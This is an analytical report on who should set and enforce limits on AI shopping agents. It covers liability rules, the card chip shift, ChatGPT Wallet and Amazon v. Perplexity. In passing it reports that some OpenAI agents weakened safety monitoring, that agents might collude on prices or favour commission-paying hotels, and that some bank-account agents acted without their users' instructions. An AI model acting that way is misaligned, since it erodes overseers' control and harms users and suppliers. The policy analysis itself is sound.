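| $10,000 | 100% | $10,000 | $50 | Yes |
| $4,000 | 100% | $10,000 | $20 | No |
| $10,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $25 | No |
| $10,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $25 | No |
| $20,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $50 | Yes |

The last two rows show the effect of a standard remedy. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if only half of victims sue, courts can restore the incentive by doubling the damages. This works for the operator with $20,000 but not for the one with $10,000, which could not pay the extra damages.

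A negligence rule can lead the poorer operator to take the precaution. The table assumes strict liability, under which the operator pays for an accident even if it took the precaution. Under negligence, an operator that took the precaution owes nothing. The operator with $4,000 then faces an expected cost of $40 (1% of $4,000) if it skips the precaution, so taking it for $30 is cheaper. This works as long as the operator has more than $3,000 to lose and victims always sue. But a court has to know what the right precaution was and whether the operator took it, so the operator needs reliable records of what its agent checked.

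Compulsory insurance would encourage the precaution through the premium. An insurer covering the full $10,000 expects to pay $100 without the precaution and $50 with it. If the insurer can verify the precaution and lowers the premium by $50, even an operator with no assets gains by spending $30 on it. But insurers have to offer the coverage, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that more policies are excluding AI-related losses as those losses grow.

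A regulator could require every operator to take the precaution, whatever its assets. But the rule would also ignore the operator's circumstances, so an operator whose agent could never lose more than $2,000 would have to spend $30 to save $10. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell the parties apart and sets the standard that suits the average one, so low-risk parties take too much care and high-risk parties too little.

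In the model, it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would if it were acting alone, and liability leads the riskier parties to do more than the standard requires. If parties have so little to lose, or so little chance of being sued, that liability adds nothing, regulation alone is just as good. For AI agents, the model supports a modest compulsory minimum for everyone, plus liability for firms that have the money to pay.

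Even a solvent firm may not bear the loss that theory assigns to it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided the blame for a leaked manuscript among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. They then divided it again without the AI system, which cannot pay. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the deployer and 15% to the AI. The deployer would have carried 55% if it had absorbed the AI's share, but the juror gave it 47% and raised the user's share to 41% and the victim's to 12%. On a $10,000 loss, the deployer would therefore pay $800 less and the victim would receive $200 less. A developer or deployer that expects juries to think this way will take less care than the theory implies.

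Companies are unlikely to agree among themselves on who bears a loss. Wagman argues that private standards are weak on liability because each company involved in setting them would prefer that another bear the loss.

### What happened when the card industry moved the loss

The American card industry deliberately changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud in shops. The bank that issued the card generally used to pay. From October 2015, the shop paid instead if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no terminal that could read chips. If both had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank remained liable. This resembles a negligence rule with one precaution that anyone can verify.

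Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found that the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that Visa's count of American shops accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 to more than 3.5 million within a few years. The government had not ordered the change, so the shift in who bore the losses is the most likely cause of much of it.

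The incentive was strong. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) compared merchants' losses before the shift with those in the first year after it in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*. Merchants' fraud losses on in-person payments without a PIN rose sixfold as a share of sales. Merchants lost more than $900 on every $1 million of magnetic-stripe payments, compared with about $2 on the same value of chip payments.

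Fraud itself fell much less clearly. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) gives the company's figure for counterfeit fraud at shops that had finished or nearly finished upgrading. But that figure leaves out any fraud that moved to other shops. Hayashi's data on debit cards cover all of them:

| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit payments | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
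|---|---|---|---|
| Networks such as Visa and Mastercard, traditionally with a signature | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 |
| Networks such as STAR and Pulse, traditionally with a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 |

On the signature networks, fraud with lost or stolen cards also almost tripled. Hayashi suggests that criminals copied card data onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, which made terminals fall back on the magnetic stripe. A chip also does little to stop a thief who has the real card if nobody asks for a PIN. The rule had given merchants a strong reason to buy terminals, but the network, not the merchant, decides whether a debit payment needs a PIN. By 2021, merchants were losing $7.90 per $10,000 on the signature networks and banks were losing $4.30.

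Some merchants could not control when the precaution they paid for took effect. Hayashi and colleagues describe small and mid-sized shops that installed chip terminals but had to wait for certification, and remained liable in the meantime. Visa later exempted counterfeit purchases under $25 from chargebacks and capped the number of fraudulent payments a bank could charge back for one account.

Liability rules for AI agents should make a party bear the loss when it skips a precaution it controls, and rule-makers should choose that precaution carefully. A rule that makes merchants liable unless they check an agent's mandate would probably lead them to check mandates, but it would not stop an agent from booking the wrong weekend under a valid mandate. The chip shift also did not change the rules for online purchases, and agents will do much of their shopping online.

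### Making the limit hold

Whoever sets a limit needs a way to stop the purchase, even if they know the risk and would pay for a mistake. The parent who cut the holiday budget after the agent had started work knew the risk and stood to lose money, but could not stop the purchase. This is a reason to put limits at points that every purchase must pass through, such as the payment. Securities regulators use brokers in a similar way.

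A party that controls access can also use that control for its own benefit. *Delegation Rights* warns that platforms may favour their own services and exclude rival agents in the name of security. For example, a marketplace might cap outside agents at ten purchases a day and leave its own agent uncapped. The party that can most easily enforce a limit should therefore not automatically get to set it. A bank can enforce a $200 cap chosen by the user, and a marketplace can enforce a speed limit written by a regulator.

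### A say or a remedy

People subject to a limit know how it harms them, but whoever sets it may not notice. When a bank blocks payment for an urgent boiler repair, it avoids a small risk but leaves the customer with a broken boiler. Unless customers can complain, choose another setting or switch banks, the bank has little reason to find out how many good purchases it blocks. A platform that shuts out an agent may likewise overlook the harm to merchants and developers.

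*Delegation Rights* proposes that platforms record a technical reason whenever they reject, suspend or terminate a certified agent. This record would help an honest developer fix a fault and a regulator spot favouritism, but it would also help a thief see which check to evade. For most limits, a prompt appeal is more useful than a vote, because voting on every limit would be slow and might favour large merchants, which can afford to send people to meetings. The platform can block a suspicious agent at once, give its owner a general reason, and disclose the details to an independent reviewer if the owner objects.

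### Buying agents that agree on a price

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The company using the agent could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the deal.

Suppose three manufacturers each let an agent spend up to $120 on a part that normally sells for $100, and the agents agree to offer no more than $80. The spending limit doesn't prevent this, and an approval step wouldn't either, because a manager would gladly approve a price of $80. The manufacturers gain from the agreement and the suppliers bear the loss, so the manufacturers fail the test of having enough at stake, even though they can stop their agents at any moment.

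The developer or user could forbid each agent from discussing prices with rival buyers' agents, which would prevent an explicit deal. But three agents built on the same model could still settle on $80 independently, or signal through their public bids. One agent's log would not be enough to distinguish such a pattern from an ordinary fall in the market price.

Someone has to compare the buyers' bids, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtual Agent Economies* that no single party may see the whole state of a system whose agents belong to many users and organisations. A marketplace could see all three agents' bids if they bargained on its site, and a commission on sales would give it a reason to oppose artificially low prices. But a marketplace that competes for large buyers might prefer not to check. The suppliers have the most to lose and would notice three customers refusing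 to go above $80 in the same week, so they need somewhere to complain. A competition authority could then demand the records of all three manufacturers, though probably long after the sales.

### Lending agents that discriminate together

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated the lending case at the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory. Their 200 credit components assess two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has a short credit history, so the estimates of its creditworthiness are noisier, with a spread of 0.65 compared with 0.30 for the other group.

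Each component marks applicants down for uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

where λ measures how much the component dislikes uncertainty. At λ = 0.3, the average starting value, two applicants with the same estimate of 0.5 would score 0.305 and 0.41. A component that approved everyone above 0.35 would refuse the one with the short history. The local check asks only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision, so the component passes.

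The researchers ran the simulation 20 times, for 400 steps each. The components adjusted λ in response to a shared signal about the lender's losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, though no component failed its local check. The researchers then added a monitor that measured the gap across all 200 components. When the gap exceeded 0.05, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and pushed the rest of the process back towards the limit. With the monitor, the gap stayed at 0.052.

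These numbers are weak evidence about real lending. The researchers programmed λ to drift upwards, so the gap was bound to grow. Their monitor could also read the gap directly and act without delay. They did not measure what the correction would cost the lender. They present the simulation as demonstrating a mechanism, and it does establish that the local check is inadequate.

It doesn't show that the problem requires many agents. By the formula above, a single component would approve the two groups at different rates, and a check on its approval rates would reveal this after enough applications. The local check fails because it covers only one decision at a time. The shared signal makes the problem worse because it pushes all 200 components in the same direction, so if one refuses an applicant, the others are likely to refuse them too.

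Blocking an individual loan decision would not solve the problem either, because each refusal is consistent with the lender's policy. Someone has to watch the pattern and have the power to change the policy. According to de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, this kind of control requires three things: every important action passes through a checkpoint, the harm can be measured as a statistic, and the controller can respond before serious damage occurs. A lender can meet these conditions for its own agents if it can tell which group applicants belong to. It also has a stake, because it risks legal claims if its lending discriminates. The three manufacturers' agents, by contrast, have no common owner, and if they bargain by direct message, no marketplace operator can observe them either.

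## Limits set by developers and users

An AI agent's developer and its user are the parties closest to it, and one or both of them set the initial limits on most of its purchases.

### How a developer limits an agent

A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or to ask before acting. It can restrict the agent's access to parts of the product, such as apps, files and payment methods, and add approval steps. It can also publish a usage policy and cut off customers who break it.

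OpenAI's agents, called dots, combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. Users decide what a dot may do without asking and can write Custom Rules for it, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break or circumvent the company's rules and safeguards may lose access.

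Users can change some of these limits, for example by connecting fewer apps or writing stricter rules. The developer decides whether they can remove an approval step. Users of Claude Code can turn approvals off, but ChatGPT Wallet requires one for every purchase. Users usually can't retrain the model. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, note that closed commercial models typically restrict changes to their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Individual users can do little more to change those responses than reword their instructions or supply examples.

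However, when a developer publishes a model's parameters, usually called its weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in their own software.

| Limit | User of the developer's product | Someone running public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Can influence it through instructions | Keeps it at first, but can remove it with further training |
| Product permissions | Can adjust them within the developer's options | Has none, except those they build |
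| Approval steps | Can turn them off if the developer allows it | Has none, except those they build |
| Usage policy | Can lose access for breaking it | May break a licence, but has no account to lose |

Contracts do not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbids customers from modifying software that OpenAI supplies for their own machines, but a component's open-source licence takes precedence where it gives customers more rights. A person who shops with a downloaded model still needs a card or an account, so limits in the payment system continue to apply.

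### How ChatGPT Wallet works

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. A dot can prepare a purchase but can't complete it alone. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed.

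OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the approval as a security measure, and it is a good one against theft. A criminal who took over the agent would find no card number to steal and couldn't pass the fingerprint check. Constantin reports that some fraud systems decline or cancel legitimate purchases by agents. The record of approval gives merchants and banks a reason to accept these purchases, because it proves that the cardholder agreed. OpenAI also says it is starting small to learn from real use.

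The approval protects users much less against a badly chosen hotel, and the terms leave that loss with them. "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf," OpenAI tells users of dots. Users must give the agent clear instructions and appropriate limits, review what it does, monitor their accounts and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider. Wallet, which also has its own terms, preserves the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. But the family in Wagman's example received the flights and hotel that the agent ordered, so those protections may not help them.

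Suing OpenAI might not help much either. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, a summary of OpenAI's general terms, a customer can recover at most $100 or the amount they paid in the past 12 months, whichever is more. If that cap applied, a subscriber who had paid $600 over the year and lost $2,000 on nonrefundable flights could recover no more than $600, even after proving that OpenAI was at fault.

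OpenAI designed the approval step and, for now, bears little of the loss when it fails. Courts may not fully accept this arrangement. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, a note from the law firm Fenwick by Melcher, Culp and Harned, says developers should not assume that having only built the technology protects them.

These terms are easier to defend while the user sees and approves every purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over entirely to agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. If the terms stayed the same, users would then be responsible for purchases they had never seen.

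### Approving the instruction instead of the purchase

Wagman argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase saves its user little effort, so users will and should approve instructions instead of individual purchases. The parent would approve a description of the holiday, and the agent would book it. But card payments rest on the assumption that a person decides, at the moment of payment, to buy a particular thing. Once that assumption no longer holds, Wagman wants it replaced with mandates that record the user's priorities as well as the budget, an agreed rule on who bears losses, and a duty on the agent's provider to serve the user's interests.

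The obvious reply is that the approval step should stay until someone can check an agent's judgement. Wagman's own account supports this. Wagman writes that a signed mandate can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted on them. If the replacements don't exist yet, removing the approval step now leaves the family with neither. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, similarly call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their intended limits and cannot override them.

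The disagreement depends partly on how much each prompt costs and how many errors users catch. Suppose an agent will make ten purchases, each with $100 at stake and a 5% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is $50. At $2 a prompt, asking the user before every purchase costs $20. If the user catches 80% of the errors, the prompts save $40, for a net gain of $20.

Reviewing the instruction once might cost $5, since the user has to read it carefully. It can only catch errors already visible in the instruction, such as the wrong weekend. If those make up 40% of the expected loss and the user catches 80% of them, the review saves $16 and nets $11. That is worse than asking every time, and would be unless visible errors made up more than 62.5% of the expected loss. But if a user tired of prompts catches only 10% of errors, asking every time loses $15, and the single review is much better.

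The case for moving approval depends on how attentive users are and how many errors come from the instruction. A developer could estimate the number of such errors by tracing returned and disputed purchases to their causes.

The two sides could also agree on some purchases. Wagman's mandate would require the agent to stop and ask in certain cases, such as before a nonrefundable booking. People who want to keep approval for now could accept such a mandate for refundable purchases, where a mistake costs little and the user can judge the result afterwards. These purchases would also give developers evidence about their agents' judgement. That evidence would be harder to collect if users had to approve every purchase until agents had proved themselves, because the agents would never buy anything unsupervised.

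### The case for developers

A developer can test its agent before release and see failures across all its customers. A parent whose agent buys tickets for the wrong weekend knows about one mistake, but a developer with ten thousand similar complaints can find the cause. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can then correct every copy at once. A bank or shop can block a bad purchase but can't repair the agent that proposed it.

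The same reach makes a developer's mistakes more serious, because an update that makes an agent slightly too willing to accept altered terms affects every customer on the same day. The developer also doesn't know that this family cares about the beach, however many bookings it sees.

Developers can also build in protections that users would struggle to add. Melcher and colleagues suggest agents that pause to show the user a website's terms before accepting them, keep audit logs and pass difficult cases to a person. They point out that platforms may refuse agents whose developers can't demonstrate such protections. This gives developers a commercial reason to be careful, at least about harms that platforms notice.

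Competition for users often pushes developers to loosen limits. If two agents shop equally well and one interrupts less, many people will choose that one. Its developer gains the customers and, under terms like OpenAI's, pays for few of the extra mistakes. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies were holding back agents that could buy things autonomously because they feared an agent connected to a bank account might drain it. Less than two years later, OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases entirely.

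Competition may explain this change, but so may better models and payment tokens that have reduced the danger of theft. Fewer prompts can also be safer, as when an automated check replaced most approvals in Claude Code. But competition could lead a developer to remove prompts even without a better check, because users notice interruptions immediately and bad purchases late or never.

### Shadow principals

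Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. The usual difficulty is that the principal can't fully observe the agent's work. Stocker and Lehr add that an AI agent may also have "shadow principals" whom the user doesn't know about. The developer, an advertiser or a platform could shape the agent's goals while the user believes that no one else controls it.

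Suppose the holiday agent finds two suitable hotels. A room near the beach costs $180 and earns the developer nothing. A room further away costs $200 and pays the developer a 15% commission, or $30. If the agent books the second room, the family pays $20 more to stay further from the beach, and the developer gains $30. A spending cap doesn't prevent this, because both rooms fit the budget. Requiring the parent's approval probably doesn't either, because $200 seems a fair price and the parent has no reason to suspect that the agent found a better room. The developer also has little reason to set a limit that would prevent it.

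OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, so it doesn't have this incentive. But it has other dealings with merchants. Its *Terms & policies* lists terms for advertising services and for product feeds from merchants. These dealings don't show that any merchant's money influences what a dot buys, but they do mean that a promise to take no commission would not remove every conflict of interest.

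The pressure may grow if people have agents browse the web for them. Advertisers pay for much of the web because people look at it, and Stocker and Lehr expect some of that money to go to AI developers instead. They add that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts it, and the more harm it can do if it later stops doing so. For example, a parent who has been happy with fifty bookings is unlikely to investigate the next one. Their essay is theoretical and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

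Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty to address this problem, modeled on the rules for financial brokers and advisers, who must disclose certain conflicts and act in their clients' best interests. Disclosure alone would be weak protection, since the family could read "we may earn a commission" and still not know that a cheaper, better room existed. Stocker and Lehr think transparency solves only part of the problem and want independent ways to measure how agents behave. For instance, an auditor could give an agent the same request many times, change only which hotel pays commission, and check whether the agent favors the hotel that pays. The auditor would need access to the agent and enough control over the commissions to run the test, and developers are unlikely to offer these unless required to.

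### The case for users

The simplest argument for letting users set the limits is that the agent is spending their money. A person may spend $60 on a ticket without explaining why, and delegating the purchase to software doesn't give anyone else a better claim to decide. Users also know what they want and how much they mind being asked for approval.

In the approval model, the stake at which an agent should ask for approval can vary widely between users. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of error and an attentive user catches 80% of its mistakes. A busy surgeon for whom each interruption costs $10 should want prompts only when more than $250 is at stake, while a retired person who loses 50 cents' worth of time should want them above $12.50. If a developer set one threshold for both, it would interrupt the surgeon too often or leave the retired person with too little protection from the agent's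 mistakes.

In a company, the "user" may be several people with different aims. An employee instructs the agent, an administrator decides who has access and the finance department pays. OpenAI lets administrators of its enterprise accounts remove people and, in some versions, inspect logs of how they use the service. This makes a company's choice of limits better informed than a household's, but the employee who finds approval prompts tedious does not bear the loss if the agent makes a mistake.

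User choice gives less protection to the many people who will keep the default settings, and to others who will approve prompts without reading them. Stocker and Lehr warn that people with fewer skills and resources depend more on ready-made agents, while sophisticated users can build or customise their own. The users who most need a good limit are therefore the least likely to write one. OpenAI's terms require "appropriate limits" without saying what is appropriate for a $2,000 holiday, so an inexperienced user could fail to meet this requirement without realising it.

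Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A traveller might tell an agent to reserve ten refundable hotel rooms and cancel nine on the last permitted day. The traveller gets a wide choice at no cost, and the hotels end up with empty rooms. Users have little reason to set the right limit when the losses fall on others, as fraud losses mostly fall on the merchant and the bank.

This suggests that users should be free to tighten any limit, but to loosen only those that protect nobody but themselves. Developers should choose safe default settings, because many users will never change them, and should not let users switch off protections that exist for others. But developers can't be relied on to set limits that work against their own hidden incentives, so someone else has to check those incentives.

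### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, argue that developers should refuse to build fully autonomous agents, even if users want them. They rank systems by how much the model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successively higher levels, it chooses which branch of the program to follow, which tools to use, and which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

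Mitchell's ranking differs from the scale by Feng and colleagues, which depends on the user's role. A simple program that reorders paper towels without supervision is highly autonomous on Feng's scale but barely autonomous on Mitchell's. A coding agent that asks for approval before every payment could still be at the top of Mitchell's ranking.

The argument starts from the premise that people give up control as the model takes over more of the program. They do give up control of the program, but it is less clear that they give up control of what the agent can do in the world. An agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer, with a $50 prepaid card, has less power over its user's money than a simpler agent connected to a bank account.

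Mitchell and colleagues then argue that risks to people grow as control passes to the system. They reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies, news and research, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. An inaccurate model that only writes text gives a wrong answer, but one error in a multi-step agent can cause several more. Security changes most at the top level of the ranking, where an agent writes new code and can create breaches its developers didn't foresee. At lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block contact with outsiders.

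This reasoning is plausible, but the review doesn't measure how often the harms occur or how large they are. For several values, including efficiency and assistance to users, it finds that benefits grow along with risks. A rising risk therefore justifies a ban only if it would still outweigh the benefits after other limits had reduced it.

The next premise is that freedom to write and run code could allow an agent to override human control. A spending cap enforced by a bank offers some protection, because code on the agent's computer doesn't change the bank's records. Safeguards within the agent's reach are less secure. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The report supports keeping controls out of the agent's reach more clearly than banning agents that write code.

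Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and conclude that systems under partial human control offer a better balance. They acknowledge that supporters hope such agents could compensate for human error and irrationality, and that highly capable AI might help with climate change or hunger. But they argue that even the most capable AI should remain under some human control. This argument is somewhat persuasive for shopping, since few purchases require software that can rewrite its own constraints. Most of the convenience comes from not being asked about small decisions, which a narrow program can handle.

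They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared different warning systems and found the error. Under the approval model, human review was worthwhile there because the possible loss was almost unlimited. The reviewers also had independent evidence. A shopper looking at a $20 order on a phone has much less to lose, and often knows only what the agent has displayed.

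The scope of the ban depends on which of two definitions of full autonomy it uses. Mitchell and colleagues first define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but their ranking omits this condition and puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. A ban based on the ranking would rule out ordinary coding agents, which people already use at work every day. The narrower definition would allow these agents as long as something reliably confines what their code can do, which makes the ban much easier to defend.

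Even the narrow version is hard for developers to carry out alone. In the paper's sketch, a fully autonomous agent consists of two commands, one that creates code and one that executes it. Anyone can add those commands to a capable model with public weights, whatever its developer intended. The shops, banks and other parties that the agent deals with then have to impose the constraints.

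## Limits set by marketplaces, banks and brokers

A marketplace, bank or broker can block an agent from its systems or restrict what the agent does there. Several large American companies have started to do this, and Amazon has gone to court over it.

### How a platform limits an agent

The simplest limit is a line in the terms of service, the contract that customers accept when they open an account. eBay's user agreement already banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of using the site without permission before an update named AI agents. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new wording side by side. The new wording adds "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review. The update mostly spelled out a ban that already covered agents. An agent that shows each order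 to a person first is still banned unless eBay has approved it, because the ban applies to every automated tool.

eBay has approved some. According to MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models*, the policy lets in bots with prior permission, such as OpenAI's, and shuts out those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. eBay had been a launch partner for OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, in 2025.

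A platform can also post instructions for visiting software. eBay did so in December 2025, and CX Network reports that similar instructions bar every automated agent except Google's shopping bot from eBay's shopping-cart pages. Such instructions rely on voluntary compliance and do not block a program that ignores them.

A platform has to recognise such a program to keep it out. A browser normally sends a website a short piece of text called a user-agent string, and the site can refuse any visitor whose string identifies it as an agent. But an agent that works through an ordinary browser can send that browser's string. Platforms therefore want agents to identify themselves, and some engineers want agents to sign their requests cryptographically so that nobody can fake their identity.

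Shopify, whose software runs online shops for many merchants, lets an agent search and fill the cart but forbids it to complete a purchase until a person has reviewed the order. This rule is looser than eBay's, but it requires the same review for a $15 phone case as for a $1,500 sofa.

The broker Robinhood offers customers a separate account for their agent. The customer moves in the money the agent may use, sets spending limits and can stop the agent at once with a kill switch. The customer bears the risk of what the agent does. Someone with $20,000 in savings who puts $500 into such an account can lose no more than $500, as long as the agent can't trade with borrowed money.

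A separate account also saves Robinhood from having to work out whether a person or a program placed an order, because orders in that account come from the agent. But a broker that earns money when customers trade, and doesn't pay for bad trades, has little reason to suggest a low spending limit.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, at first used its own Amazon accounts to buy goods for customers. In a letter to the company, Amazon (2025) complained that a feature called "Buy with Pro" had been placing orders this way since at least November 2024, and that this could make returns difficult. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Customers could log in to their own Amazon accounts and have the Assistant shop there.

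The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and the browser on the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, which became central to the case.

Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Comet's user-agent string did not reveal that an agent was at work. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity got around a technical block within a day in August 2025. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the string to escape a block.

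Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The district judge thought it a close call but sided with Amazon, and on 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to stop using the Assistant on Amazon while the case went on. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The cost of the staff time Amazon had spent detecting and blocking Comet easily exceeded the $5,000 requirement. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping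 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that Amazon would probably fail to prove access, the first element of its claim.

The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the panel had to decide who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court had earlier defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The panel held that the user had entered with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

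Perplexity had likened Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent through users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. But the court in that case assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers, and its analysis addressed whether the company had permission.

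The precedent Perplexity relied on most was also a poor match for the case. It concerned a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users, and Smith acknowledged that the Assistant appears to do more than that.

Because the Assistant is a tool and not a person, it can't be the one who accessed Amazon, but that leaves open whether the customer or Perplexity was using it. A customer who types "buy AA batteries" chooses the goal, and Perplexity's servers determine nearly every click. The panel's answer depends more on which computer connected to Amazon than on who made the decisions, so it will seem harder to defend as agents become more autonomous and users decide less.

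Smith had a stronger argument based on the statute's criminal provisions. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly, and the same reading applies in civil suits under those laws. If Perplexity's access to Amazon counted as a break-in, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy batteries might have helped commit a federal crime. The panel thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Its witnesses said that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. Smith considered this harm abstract, and thought it equally uncertain how much customers would blame the Assistant for a worse experience, since they had chosen to use it. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks and that Perplexity had since addressed them. Only one of the cyber risks in the expert's declaration involved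 a shopping website other than Amazon's, and none involved Amazon's own.

The panel did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity's control of the Assistant could amount to entering Amazon's servers. In a footnote, Smith wrote that the ruling did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users".

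### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the panel understood, it may have the different facts that the panel did not rule on.

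Amazon began to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

The message is addressed to the customer because the customer is bound by the contract. Amazon can block the agent or close the account of a customer who keeps using it, but closing the account punishes someone who may only have wanted help with shopping. It is less clear what Amazon can do under the contract to a developer that never accepted it. Amazon might succeed with a claim that the developer encouraged customers to break their agreements, but the panel did not rule on claims of that kind.

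Muse may also have a weaker defence than Comet against a hacking claim. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computer, not the customer's, presumably connects to Amazon. OpenAI's dots also have their own computers. A court that followed Smith's reasoning closely could find that Meta and OpenAI access the store even though Perplexity does not. "Buy with Pro" would have been even more exposed to such a claim, because Perplexity managed the accounts itself.

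Where an agent's software runs would be an odd basis for a legal distinction. An agent that buys the wrong batteries does the same damage from a user's computer as from the cloud, and a well-secured cloud machine may be safer than a home laptop infected with malware. If the distinction stands, developers will have a legal reason to run agents on users' own computers, whether or not that makes shopping safer.

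### The bank blocks

An agent with access to a bank account may be able to reach everything in it, whereas a mistaken order on Amazon usually costs the price of one item. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that large American banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres, and some had tried to act, apparently independently of the customer's instructions.

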